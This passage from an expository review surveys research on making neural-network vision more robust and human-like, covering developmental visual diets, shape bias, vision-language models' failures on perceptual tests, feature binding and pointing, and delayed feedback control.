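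These defences don't make networks see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust ImageNet networks to generate 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network agreed with people about half the time on the pictures made with it, but the average had to be 50% because each person's choice matched exactly one of the two networks. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

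Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, connect this difference with the remaining vulnerability. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence. By repeating this many times, they estimated how many independent ways an image can vary while the network still classifies it as a cat. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of object. Such a network classifies so many images as cats that a small alteration is enough to turn almost any picture into one of them.

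Among 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images, but even the best accepted far more than people would. Neither a VOneBlock nor a similarity loss directly trains a network to reject images that people see as noise. The evidence from the 18 networks is correlational, so it is unclear whether training a network to reject such images would be enough to make it robust.

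## Does starting with poor eyesight make vision more robust?

Newborn babies have to be within 20 feet of something to see the detail an adult with normal sight sees from 600 feet, and they are much less sensitive to contrast and colour. Neural networks usually learn from sharp, full-colour photographs from the beginning. Some researchers suspect that this poor early eyesight is good for people, and have given networks a similar start. Unlike adding a simulated visual cortex, this approach changes only the training images, not the network's design.

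### Children who missed their first months of sight

The idea came from people born with cataracts, a clouding of the lens that can keep any pattern from reaching the retina. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001), in *Early visual experience and face processing*, tested 14 patients who had seen no patterns for their first two to six months. Surgeons had then removed the clouded lenses, and all the patients had at least nine years of visual experience before the test. They saw one face for a fifth of a second, then a second face, and judged whether the two were the same. Some pairs differed only in the shape of the eyes and mouth, and others only in the spacing of these features.

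When the features changed shape, the patients were right 80% of the time, about the same as people of their age with normal sight (79%). When only the spacing changed, the patients scored 62% and people with normal sight scored 81%, with chance at 50%. Patients who had gone without sight for longer did no worse than the rest, so two months may be enough to cause the deficit.

Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues proposed in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (2018) that the harm comes from what these children see after surgery. A newborn's blurred sight hides fine detail, so the brain has to learn from large-scale structure, such as the layout of a face. A child who gains sight later skips some of this stage because the retina keeps maturing behind the cataract, as *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025) explains.

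The older explanation is that the brain needs patterned input during an early sensitive period. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* describes "sleeper effects", in which a lack of early input stops the brain from forming structures that an ability will need years later. *Brief Postnatal Visual Deprivation Triggers Long-Lasting Interactive Structural and Functional Reorganization* reports that two or three months without sight seem to be enough to permanently change the thickness of the visual cortex.

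Two facts favour the older explanation. Sight takes years to reach adult sharpness, so a baby treated at four months has missed only part of the blurry period. The deficit also seems narrow. *Deficits in Sensitivity to Spacing After Early Visual Deprivation in Humans* (Robbins, Nishimura and colleagues, 2010) tested ten patients on the spacing of features in human faces, monkey faces and houses, and found them below normal only for human faces. If early blur taught the brain to combine information across large areas in general, these patients should have trouble with houses too. This evidence isn't decisive, because the study had to use spacing changes about twice as large for houses to match the difficulty of the faces, and earlier tests had found that such patients also have trouble judging overall shape and motion.

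### Blur first or blur throughout

Vogelsang and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training a convolutional network to recognise faces. When training began with blurred images and moved on to sharp ones, the network's units combined information from larger areas of the image, and the network recognised faces better across a range of blur levels.

Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and got the same result, but pointed out that a network trained only on sharp images was better at recognising sharp ones. The blur-first network scored higher only when the test also included blurred images. A network they trained on a mix of sharp and blurred images from the start did better than the blur-first network at every level of blur. In a further test, two networks each made 500 passes through the mixed images, and the one that first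 made 250 extra passes through blurred images did worse.

The National Eye Institute, which funded the 2018 study, suggested that children might benefit if their acuity improved more gradually after cataract surgery. The simulation results depend so much on the choice of control that they are a weak basis for changing the children's treatment.

A later study does find a small advantage for starting with blur. Raj, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs for 200 passes. They blurred every image in the first 40 passes and a fifth of the images after that. These are the error rates, in %:

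| Training images | Clean test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| All sharp | 5.43 | 24.60 |
| All blurred at first, then a fifth blurred | 6.63 | 17.58 |
| A fifth blurred throughout | 6.18 | 18.02 |
| All blurred at first, then all sharp | 20.21 | 23.52 |

Blurring a fifth of the images throughout training gave 94% of the blur-first network's benefit on corrupted images. About 36% of the blur-first network's training images were blurred, and this larger share could account for the remaining 0.44 points. When the team stopped using blurred images after the first 20 passes, most of the benefit disappeared. The resulting network's high error on clean images is surprising after 180 passes through sharp ones, so the result needs repeating. But it fits the rest of the evidence, which suggests that networks benefit mainly from continuing to train on blurred images, not from starting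 with them.

### Shape bias and the cue-conflict test

Researchers also want to know whether a poor start changes which features a network uses. They usually measure shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when its shape and surface texture conflict. Geirhos and colleagues introduced the standard test, known as the cue-conflict test, in 2019. Its 1,280 images, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes them, each combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. If Nₛ answers match the shape and Nₜ match the texture, then

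shape bias = Nₛ / (Nₛ + Nₜ).

Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90, while networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4.

The formula ignores answers that match neither object. A network that named the shape in 9 images, the texture in 1 and something else in the other 90 would score 0.9, so a high score doesn't prove that a network recognises shapes well. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) adds that the test measures which cue wins when the two disagree, not how much a network relies on each in ordinary photographs. The human scores may also be too high. People in the original experiment chose their answers from icons that resembled silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape, according to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025).

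### A visual diet from birth to age 25

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, copied human development in much more detail than the blur studies. They collected measurements of people's acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to age 25, fitted smooth curves to them, and turned the curves into three filters for training images:

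1. Blur represents poor acuity. For an image w pixels wide and an acuity of x, the width of the blur in pixels is σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x). In an image 224 pixels wide, that is about 9 pixels for a newborn (20/600) and 0.3 for an adult (20/20).
2. The contrast filter splits the image into waves of different widths and directions, then deletes every wave whose power is below T = Pₘₐₓ × β(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1). Here Pₘₐₓ is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, t is age in months, and β and λ are settings. With β at 0.0001, the filter for a newborn deletes waves with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. When C reaches 1, it deletes nothing.
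3. The colour filter blends a grey copy of the image with the full-colour original, and the share of colour grows with age.

Each pass through the training images represents one, two or four months of growth. The team tried 48 combinations of settings on a small set of images and chose three versions of this developmental visual diet (DVD). DVD-S favours shape bias, DVD-P favours accuracy, and DVD-B balances the two. They then trained a ResNet-50 with each version on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories.

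Ordinary training produced a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. DVD-P raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65.0%. DVD-B reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about 4.3 points of accuracy. DVD-S, which favors shape over accuracy the most, reached a shape bias of 0.90, the same as a four-year-old's.

Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly for the shape bias they produced, so a different test of shape is more convincing. In IllusionBench, the parts of a scene are arranged to form a shape such as a guitar or a bird. DVD-S identified 36% of these shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on photographs restyled as paintings, which usually does well on the cue-conflict test. DVD-S also beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but this comparison is less useful because both models are now old and the printed prompt asks only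 for a label, although Lu and colleagues report telling the models to look for the shape.

### Corruptions and attacks

The diet also made networks more robust. The team tested DVD-B on 16 types of image corruption. When the corruption was strong, DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when image quality was poor, for example from heavy compression. Both networks had also trained with ordinary augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as rotation, brightness shifts and some blur), so the diet's benefit is in addition to any from augmentation.

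The strongest multi-step attack cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 11% and DVD-B's to 39%. The filters are off during testing, so they can't protect the network by hiding its gradient, as the simulated retina may have done. But the attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.001, and researchers test strong defences against changes about sixteen times as large.

In their supplement, Lu and colleagues compare DVD-B with adversarially trained networks. Those networks held up well against gradient-based attacks, but DVD-B did better against what the team calls black-box attacks, with about twice the accuracy under the strongest black and white specks. These "attacks" are random noise, so the result shows that DVD-B handles noise better, not that it resists a wider range of attackers. DVD-B also matched or beat adversarial training on most other corruptions, with compression the main exception,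 and needed less than a quarter of the computing time. DVD-B therefore looks like the better choice for a camera that has to work in snow or poor light, but it is no substitute for adversarial training in a system that someone may deliberately try to fool.

### Development or augmentation?

If development itself matters, the same filtered images should help less when shown in a different order. Lu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the simulated ages at random. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in the natural order kept a higher shape bias than the one trained in the shuffled order. They report this comparison only for shape bias, so it doesn't show that the order improves robustness.

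*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did test robustness. Its networks learned without labels by matching different views of the same object in videos. During training, the images went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. With the colour change alone, the error score on corrupted images was 84.8 in the natural order, 87.3 in a shuffled order and 94.1 in reverse. However, the reversed network finished training on nearly grey images, which prepared it poorly for a test in colour.

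A second experiment avoids that problem. Each network spent the first 30% of its training on infant-like images, in natural or shuffled order, and the rest on ordinary ones. In all four designs tested, the networks trained in the natural order had 5 to 20 points lower error on corrupted images from a baby's head-mounted camera. This is the best evidence that order matters, but it may be flawed because these networks kept learning to match neighbouring video frames in the second phase, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those trained in the shuffled order did too.

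The other important control in Lu and colleagues' study used the filters separately:

| Filters used in training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Most of these figures each come from a single trained network, but the gap between blur and contrast is probably too large to be due to chance. Contrast alone also gave the most robustness of the three. Blur and colour helped mainly against blurring and compression, and did little against noise or bad weather.

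This result fits poorly with the original hypothesis that blur was the main factor. It also suggests a simpler explanation for the diet's success. The strongest waves in an image mostly carry the overall outlines of objects, while the weak ones carry much of the texture. The contrast filter deletes the weak ones, so the network may learn to use shape simply because much of the texture is missing. Researchers could test this by applying the contrast filter to a random share of the images throughout training, keeping the total amount of filtering the same, and measuring robustness as well as shape bias. On present evidence, the filtered images probably account for most of the improvement, and their order for some of it.

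### Does relying on shape cause robustness?

Lu and colleagues attribute their networks' robustness to shape-based features. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, had already tested that idea by raising shape bias in several ways. They trained networks on different kinds of image and then, except for the first network, on a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs. The shape bias figures here follow from the networks' answers to 100 cue-conflict images:

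| First training images | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.22 | 64.7 |
| Outlines | 0.75 | 62.0 |
| Photographs restyled as paintings | 0.94 | 77.6 |
| Outlines restyled as paintings | 0.90 | 71.8 |
| Restyled outlines blended with photographs | 0.63 | 79.0 |

Training on outlines more than tripled the shape bias but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network had the second-lowest shape bias, after the ordinary network. Every network trained on restyled images was more robust than those that weren't, so Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

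They also found that an ordinary network already has features that remain useful when images are corrupted. When they used blurred images to retrain only the settings that rescale each feature, without changing the filters, accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. The network had apparently been giving those features too little weight.

*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compared networks trained with different augmentations and found that those with more shape bias usually coped better with changes of style but worse with noise. Among the DVD networks, robustness mostly rose with shape bias, from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S. But those versions also differ in how long and how heavily they filter the images, and those differences could raise both shape bias and robustness. An engineer should therefore choose training images by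 testing the network on the disturbances expected in use, and treat shape bias as a clue to how the network works.

### Larger datasets and newer designs

Lu and colleagues repeated their shape-bias tests on ImageNet, with eight other network designs and with two methods of learning without labels. The diet raised shape bias each time without any retuning of the settings, so the effect is probably not peculiar to one network. There is much less evidence that the gain in robustness carries over to other networks and datasets. In Raj and colleagues' blur experiments, the average error on corrupted images fell from 25.0% to 18.8% for the small ResNet, but only from 17.0% to 16.4% for ConvNeXt, a more modern design that was already more robust. In the head-camera experiment, Cai and colleagues trained their networks on about 35,000 video frames, far fewer than the 1.5 million photographs in ecoset.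 No independent team appears to have tested the full diet on a collection larger than ecoset, so it may add little to models whose training data already contain plenty of dim, blurred and badly compressed photographs.

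## What do tests designed for human vision reveal about vision-language models?

A doctor who suspects that a stroke has damaged a patient's vision can choose from dozens of short tests. The patient might compare the lengths of two lines, find a shape hidden among others, or name the objects in drawings. The pattern of good and bad scores helps the doctor identify which stage of vision is damaged. Vision-language models can take the same tests because they also receive a picture and a question.

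Between August and November 2024, researchers gave 51 tests of vision to three leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty-nine came from clinical batteries and 22 from a collection based on classic psychology experiments. In the low-level tests, the models had to compare the length, size or angle of simple figures. In the mid-level tests, they had to group fragments into a shape or recognise one shape behind another. The high-level tests mostly involved naming or matching objects. Most of the pictures could not have been in the models' training data, because the researchers had scanned them from clinical booklets that aren't online or generated them with a program.

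Clinicians usually regard a score as a significant deficit if it is more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults:

(score − healthy average) / (standard deviation of healthy scores) < −2.

Of the 50 tests with suitable norms, GPT-4o and Claude each had significant deficits on 18, and Gemini had them on 16. If healthy scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of healthy people fall below the cutoff for a deficit on any one test, so a healthy adult would typically fall below it on about one test in 50. Yet the models named ordinary objects at least as well as people did. They named separate letters and shapes with normal accuracy, but their accuracy fell considerably when the same letters and shapes overlapped.

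The pattern of deficits is more informative than their exact number, which depends on how much healthy adults' scores vary. A model that scores 95% has a deficit if healthy adults average 98% with a standard deviation of 1 point, but a model that scores 60% does not if they average 80% with a standard deviation of 12 points. One battery had only five questions per test, so a single mistake lowered the score by 20 points. Most of the naming tasks were in the high-level group, so the models may have done well on that group partly because they are good at naming.

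Calling a vision-language model's low score a "deficit" is only an analogy with brain damage. A patient's low score is evidence of damage because healthy brains are organised in similar ways and we know how well healthy people perform. A model has not been damaged, and it may never have had the ability being tested. Two tests that rely on the same area of the human brain may also rely on quite different parts of a model's network. The scores show what a model fails to do, but we need other experiments to explain why.

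### Harder tests and newer models

The 2024 scores are out of date, but newer models showed the same weakness on several tests from 2026. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions based on textbooks and visual tests for children under 12. The questions involve spotting small differences, following lines through crossings, working out three-dimensional structures and continuing patterns. Adults scored 94.1%. When the test came out in January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. On a subset of 20 questions, Gemini did better than the average three-year-old but about 20 points worse than six-year-olds.

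Gemini's scores varied greatly from task to task. It scored 67.9% on logical patterns but only 20.5% on counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden. Adults scored 100% on the block task. In *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored lowest on following paths and searching for items in order, at 48 out of 100. Its overall score was 67.3, compared with 95.3 for children aged six or seven, although only three children took the test.

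Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, designed a harder test, ActiveVision, around tasks that people solve by looking back at a picture repeatedly. It has 17 tasks with five questions each. The shapes and paths are irregular, so a model can't easily put everything it needs into a short description and then reason from that. These are the results from July 2026 for the best model, GPT-5.5:

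| What the task demands | Example | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a whole picture | Count the closed loops in a tangle | 12% | 95% |
| Following a path | List the coloured regions a curve visits, in order | 4% | 100% |
| Comparing distant details | Count the shapes that match a template | 14% | 94% |

Overall, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, and three people averaged 96.1%. The gap between models and people is clear, but the ranking of the models is uncertain because GPT-5.5's score amounts to only nine correct answers. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6% and made each question nearly a hundred times more expensive.

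The models' mistakes followed patterns. They missed a larger share of the objects when there were more to count. When following a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. When comparing two panels, they tended to report no difference. At its three highest settings, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and never reported a false one, as it would if it always answered "same".

### Where code and tools help

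Zhang and her colleagues also tested three AI agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs. GPT-5.5 scored 37.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 24.7% and Claude Fable 5 50.6%. Code helped most with comparing details, because a program can cut out a template and measure how well it matches other shapes. The agents scored between 43% and 66% on those tasks. On the 25 path-following questions they got only 1, 3 and 10 right, and none ever counted tangled loops correctly. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question, while people took about half a minute.

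One question showed a net of beads and strands against cobblestones and asked how many areas the net enclosed. For a connected network, Euler's formula gives the answer:

enclosed areas = strands − beads + 1.

One agent's program detected 67 strands and 56 beads in a net, so the agent answered 12. The net had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the correct answer was 10. The agent had chosen the right formula, but its program had missed parts of the net against the textured stones. In a maze, another agent's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor. The agent inspected the route the program had drawn and accepted it, although a person would have seen at a glance that it went through the hedge. Code can replace some visual judgements, but an agent with poor vision can't reliably check whether its code has worked.

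*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models in a way that rules out this kind of help. Its 54 tasks include outlining cells, marking what has changed between two pictures and drawing the parts of a room that furniture hides. A model can zoom in on the picture, add a numbered grid and lay its own drawing on top. It must then write a program that draws the answer. The program never receives the picture, so everything in the drawing has to come from what the model saw or inferred.

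Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2, a difference too small to establish a winner. These scores include partial credit, so they don't show that models have improved since ActiveVision, which gave credit only for exact answers. On the same tasks, all ten models tested scored 14 to 36 points higher for getting the general content right than for drawing it accurately. Similarly, models in 2024 could name objects but struggled to compare simple lines. There are no human scores for comparison, and most of the tasks have only one test picture.

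For a fixed task, a specialist program may still be a better choice than a general model. A network designed to trace blood vessels in the retina scored 97.5 on a task where the best general model scored 18.8. But specialists adapted from other tasks scored below 8 on hidden floor plans.

The three leading models averaged 26 to 94 views of the pictures per task. On a circuit board with two defects, Gemini took 70 views and found both, while Claude took 7 and missed one. This single comparison is weak evidence that looking more often helps, but psychologists have long known that people make certain mistakes when they can't look at objects one at a time.

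### Features attached to the wrong object

In the early 1980s, the psychologist Anne Treisman and her colleagues studied how people combine colours and shapes. If people see a green square and a red circle but can't attend to each in turn, they sometimes report a red square, combining the colour of one object with the shape of the other. This mistake, called an illusory conjunction, is a failure of binding, or keeping track of which features belong to which object.

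Binding also affects how long people take to find things. A green circle among red circles seems to "pop out", and people find it quickly however many red circles there are. A green L among red Ls and green Ts has no unique feature, because it shares its color with the Ts and its shape with the other Ls. People take longer to find it when there are more letters, which suggests that they check the letters in turn.

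*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both kinds of search. All four were always right when the target had a unique colour, even among 50 distractors. When they had to find a combination of features, they scored about 90% with five objects, and their accuracy fell substantially as the number of distractors grew. A simple limit on the number of objects can't explain this drop, because adding objects didn't reduce accuracy when the target had a unique colour.

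More direct evidence came from varying which features objects shared. A picture with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle contains everything needed to imagine a yellow X. The models made more mistakes when describing pictures that contained more of these overlapping trios. Splitting a picture into separate images, each with fewer objects, helped. GPT-4V correctly identified all the objects' features in 85% of the single pictures and 100% of the split ones.

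Vision-language models tend to struggle with the same visual searches as people, but they respond differently. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,250 people with three small Google models as they searched the same displays for a solid yellow square or cube. Across 18 types of search, the error rates of people and models correlated at 0.82. When the target was absent, people took longer and made fewer mistakes. The models answered immediately, and in hard searches they often favoured "present" or "absent" whatever the picture showed. In the hardest searches, they missed up to 79% of the targets.

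People also used colour in a way the models didn't. In one search, the yellow square was among yellow circles and blue squares. In another, blue circles replaced some of these, which reduced the number of yellow circles from 64 to 42 in a display of 128 objects. This change made the search harder for the models but easier for people, probably because they could ignore everything blue. The models couldn't reason before answering, so the result may not apply to models that can.

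### Why reusable features interfere

Campbell and colleagues explain binding errors by the way networks represent objects. A network could have a separate code for every combination of colour and shape, such as "green X" or "yellow X", which would take 225 codes for 15 colours and 15 shapes. If it instead combined reusable codes for colours and shapes, it would need only 30, and it could apply what it learned about yellow objects to a yellow shape it had never seen. But two objects of the same colour would then share part of their code, and on this view binding errors arise because information about one can interfere with information about the other.

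We can work through a small display by hand. Suppose the question is whether a picture contains a yellow X:

| Display | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Green X | Green triangle | Yellow triangle | No |
| B | Yellow X | Green triangle | Green triangle | Yes |

Both displays contain two green objects, one yellow object, one X and two triangles. A system that only added up the features would get the same totals each time, so it couldn't answer correctly for both. Real models also keep information about position, so they are often right, but the shared features still make the two displays easy to confuse.

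Now suppose the system checks one object at a time and counts how many features that object shares with a yellow X. In display A, the green X scores 1, the green triangle 0 and the yellow triangle 1. None scores 2, so the answer is no. In display B, the first object scores 2, so the answer is yes and the search can stop. Adding the scores would give 2 for both displays, so the total would again fail to distinguish them.

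Campbell's team predicted that ordinary training on such tasks would help only by replacing reusable codes with separate ones, which would make a model worse at handling new combinations. They suggested teaching models to process objects one at a time instead.

### Evidence from inside the models

Three members of that team later helped test these ideas in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026). To find out whether models use reusable codes, the researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with public weights, single letters in four shapes and four colours. They placed each of the 16 combinations in 81 positions, recorded the model's internal activity and averaged it across positions. They then measured how similar the averaged activity was for every pair of combinations.

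If the model reuses its codes, a red L should be more similar to a red T or a blue L than to a blue T. On a simple scale, the similarity would be 1 for identical objects, 0.5 for objects that share one feature and 0 for objects that share none. If every combination has its own code, all pairs of different objects should be equally dissimilar. The model's similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second.

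The second figure isn't evidence for separate codes, even if it looks high. In both ideal patterns, every object is identical to itself, and that overlap alone gives the patterns a correlation of 0.63 across the table's 256 cells. A model with perfectly reusable codes would therefore produce the same figure. Two other models also fitted the reusable pattern better, though one fitted it less closely, at 0.62.

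Attention is the calculation that determines how much each part of the picture contributes to the model's next word. When Qwen2.5-VL searched for a target, objects that shared the target's colour or shape received more attention than objects that shared neither. This pattern is expected if reusable codes interfere with each other.

### How pointing guides a search

Some models can already work through objects in turn. The developers of Molmo, another open VLM, trained it to "point" by writing the coordinates of each object before giving a count. But writing coordinates one after another doesn't prove that the model attends to the objects one after another. Haputhanthri and colleagues therefore calculated the centre of the model's attention while it wrote each pair of coordinates. If A(x, y) is the attention given to position (x, y), the horizontal centre is

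Σ x A(x, y) / Σ A(x, y),

and the vertical centre is the same with y in place of the first x. They ignored positions with less than 90% of the maximum attention. The centres moved from object to object and matched the written coordinates best in layer 19 of the network.

To test whether attention controlled the pointing, the team replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another. The model then tended to write the second object's coordinates. The effect was strongest in layer 19 and came from a small group of "search heads", the team's name for certain attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel).

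The team could predict which wrong answer a change would produce, which is better evidence than removing a part and seeing what fails, as in the transistor experiment. Qwen2.5-VL also has search heads. Preventing them from attending to the picture greatly reduced the model's accuracy, while blocking randomly chosen heads in the same way had little effect.

When the team used the swaps to move the model's attention ahead to a later object, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they moved its attention back to an earlier object, it didn't start again from that point. The model seems to follow a fixed order and keep some record of how far it has got.

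### Training a model to point before answering

The team trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to search for a coloured letter among 50 objects, to test whether pointing solves the binding problem. One learned to answer directly, while the other learned to write each object's coordinates, shape and colour, stop if it found the target, and then answer. One training example lists six blue Fs, then a blue H, and ends with the answer "true".

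Every training picture that contained a target had only one. On new combinations of colour and shape, both versions were nearly perfect with one target, but only the version that pointed continued to do well with several. Extra targets should make the task easier, so the version that answered directly had probably learned some pattern peculiar to pictures with one target. Extra targets also shorten a search that checks objects in turn. If the order is unrelated to where the targets are, a model searching 50 objects will check an average of 51 / (k + 1) to find the first of k targets. That is 25.5 objects for one target and 4.6 for ten. If there is no target, it has to check all 50.

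In the counting test, both versions trained on pictures with at most ten objects and were then tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The version that pointed still counted well, but the accuracy of the version that answered directly fell to 0%. That drop is weak evidence of poor vision, because the right answer had never been more than ten during training, and a model that had learned never to give a larger number would score 0% however well it perceived the objects. The version that pointed numbered the objects as it went, so it could read the total from its last label. But answering directly also generalised poorly when the pictures contained a different variety of objects, which a limited range of answers can't explain as easily.

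Longer answers give a model more computation, which alone could have produced the improvement. To check, the team trained versions that wrote dots instead of coordinates, or that described each object before pointing to it. Writing the coordinates immediately before the description worked best. This fits with Campbell and colleagues' experiments, in which models were told to describe each shape before answering and accuracy still fell. Listing objects seems to help most when each description is tied to a place in the picture.

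Training a model on direct answers can teach it a search that works on larger displays than those it was trained on. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to say which quarter of a picture contained a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s. The training pictures had up to 49 distractors, but the model also improved on pictures with 50 to 99, and on finding a T among Ls. It did not improve at finding a particular combination of shape and colour, so in this experiment the training didn't help with binding colour to shape.

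### How far pointing could go

Haputhanthri and colleagues had to train the model separately for each task, using examples that listed the right coordinates. A program that generates artificial pictures can also produce these lists, because it places every object itself. They doubt this approach would work for a wide range of tasks, and suggest looking for ways to reward a model for successful searches without showing it every step.

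Real photographs were also harder. After training on more than 21,000 of them, the version that pointed was better than the version that answered directly at counting larger numbers of objects, but both struggled even with numbers they had seen in training. The team doesn't report whether training a model to point affects its other abilities.

Pointing may help less with the path-following tasks in ActiveVision. A rope in a tangle isn't a set of separate objects, so a model would need to choose a series of points along it. If it chose the wrong strand at a crossing, all the later points would be on the wrong rope, however carefully it listed them. Researchers could test this by training a model to place points along ropes with a few crossings and testing it on ropes with many more.

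## What do movement disorders and delayed senses teach about control?

People with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, may see a cup clearly and still miss it. The hand overshoots, overcorrects, and swings from side to side as it nears the cup. A robot arm can do much the same when a slow network connects it to its controller. Sharper vision wouldn't help much in either case, because information about the movement arrives late and the arm's position has to be estimated in the meantime.

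### Why late corrections make errors grow

Suppose a controller moves a hand towards a target at a speed proportional to the latest error it has received. If x is the distance from the target, k is the strength of the correction and T is the delay, then

rate of change of x at time t = −k × x(t − T).

Without a delay, the hand settles smoothly however large k is. With a delay, it settles only if

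kT < π/2.

For a delay of 0.1 seconds, k must stay below about 15.7 per second. Up to about 3.7, the hand approaches the target without overshooting. Between 3.7 and 15.7 it overshoots and comes back, but each swing is smaller than the last.

At the limit, the swings never die out. A full cycle takes four times the delay, or 0.4 seconds, so the controller is always responding to the error from a quarter of a cycle earlier. As the hand crosses the target, the controller is responding to the hand's farthest position, so it drives the hand across at full speed. By the time the controller senses the crossing, the hand is just as far away on the other side. If k is any larger, the hand travels farther during the delay, and each swing is bigger than the last.

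Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control that can be leveraged*, describe the general rule behind this limit. A correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the error instead of opposing it. Turning a speed into a position already adds a lag of a quarter of a cycle, so the delay can add at most another quarter, or π/2 radians.

A weak correction is safe but slow. In people, the delay between seeing and moving is about 110 to 160 milliseconds (Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg, 2022, *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay*), which would cap k at about 10 to 14 per second. Some movements end before vision can correct them much. For example, top table tennis players complete forehand topspin strokes in less than 200 milliseconds (*A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*).

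### Forward models and the Smith predictor

A controller can avoid much of the delay by acting on the predictions of a forward model. The Smith predictor, named after the engineer Otto Smith, combines such a model with late feedback:

1. The controller sends a command to the arm and a copy of it to the forward model, which predicts where the arm is now.
2. The predictor stores that prediction for as long as the senses take to report.
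3. When the report arrives, the predictor subtracts the stored prediction from it. The difference shows what the model failed to foresee, such as a push.
4. The controller acts on the current prediction plus that difference.

Suppose a hand has been moving at 50 centimetres per second and the senses are 0.15 seconds late. The hand is really at 27.5 cm, but the latest report puts it at 20 cm. The predictor's estimate depends on how good its model is:

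| Forward model | Prediction for now | Stored prediction | Report minus stored | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.5 | 20 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Assumes a speed 20% too high | 33 | 24 | −4 | 29 |
| Assumes a delay of 0.10 s | 27.5 | 22.5 | −2.5 | 25 |

Even the model with the wrong speed is only 1.5 cm off, compared with 7.5 cm for a controller that relies on the report alone. With the wrong delay, the model estimates that the hand is 2.5 cm behind its true position, so the controller pushes harder than it should even though nothing has slowed the hand. If the delay keeps changing, as it does over a wireless network, this false error changes too.

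Like ordinary feedback, the predictor also can't respond to an unexpected push until the sensory signal arrives. And it can't stabilise most unstable systems, such as a stick balanced on a fingertip, because any small error in the prediction keeps growing. Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg show that a related design avoids this limitation by using each delayed signal to correct the forward model's internal state, instead of just adding the difference between the signal and the prediction to the model's output.

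### Ataxia as a natural experiment

Ataxia is the uncoordinated movement that follows damage to the cerebellum. It offers a natural experiment because the damage seems to impair prediction while leaving feedback largely intact. *Cerebellar Contributions to Action and Cognition* (Tsay and Ivry, 2025) reviews the evidence, much of it from studies that compare a task that needs prediction with a similar one that doesn't.

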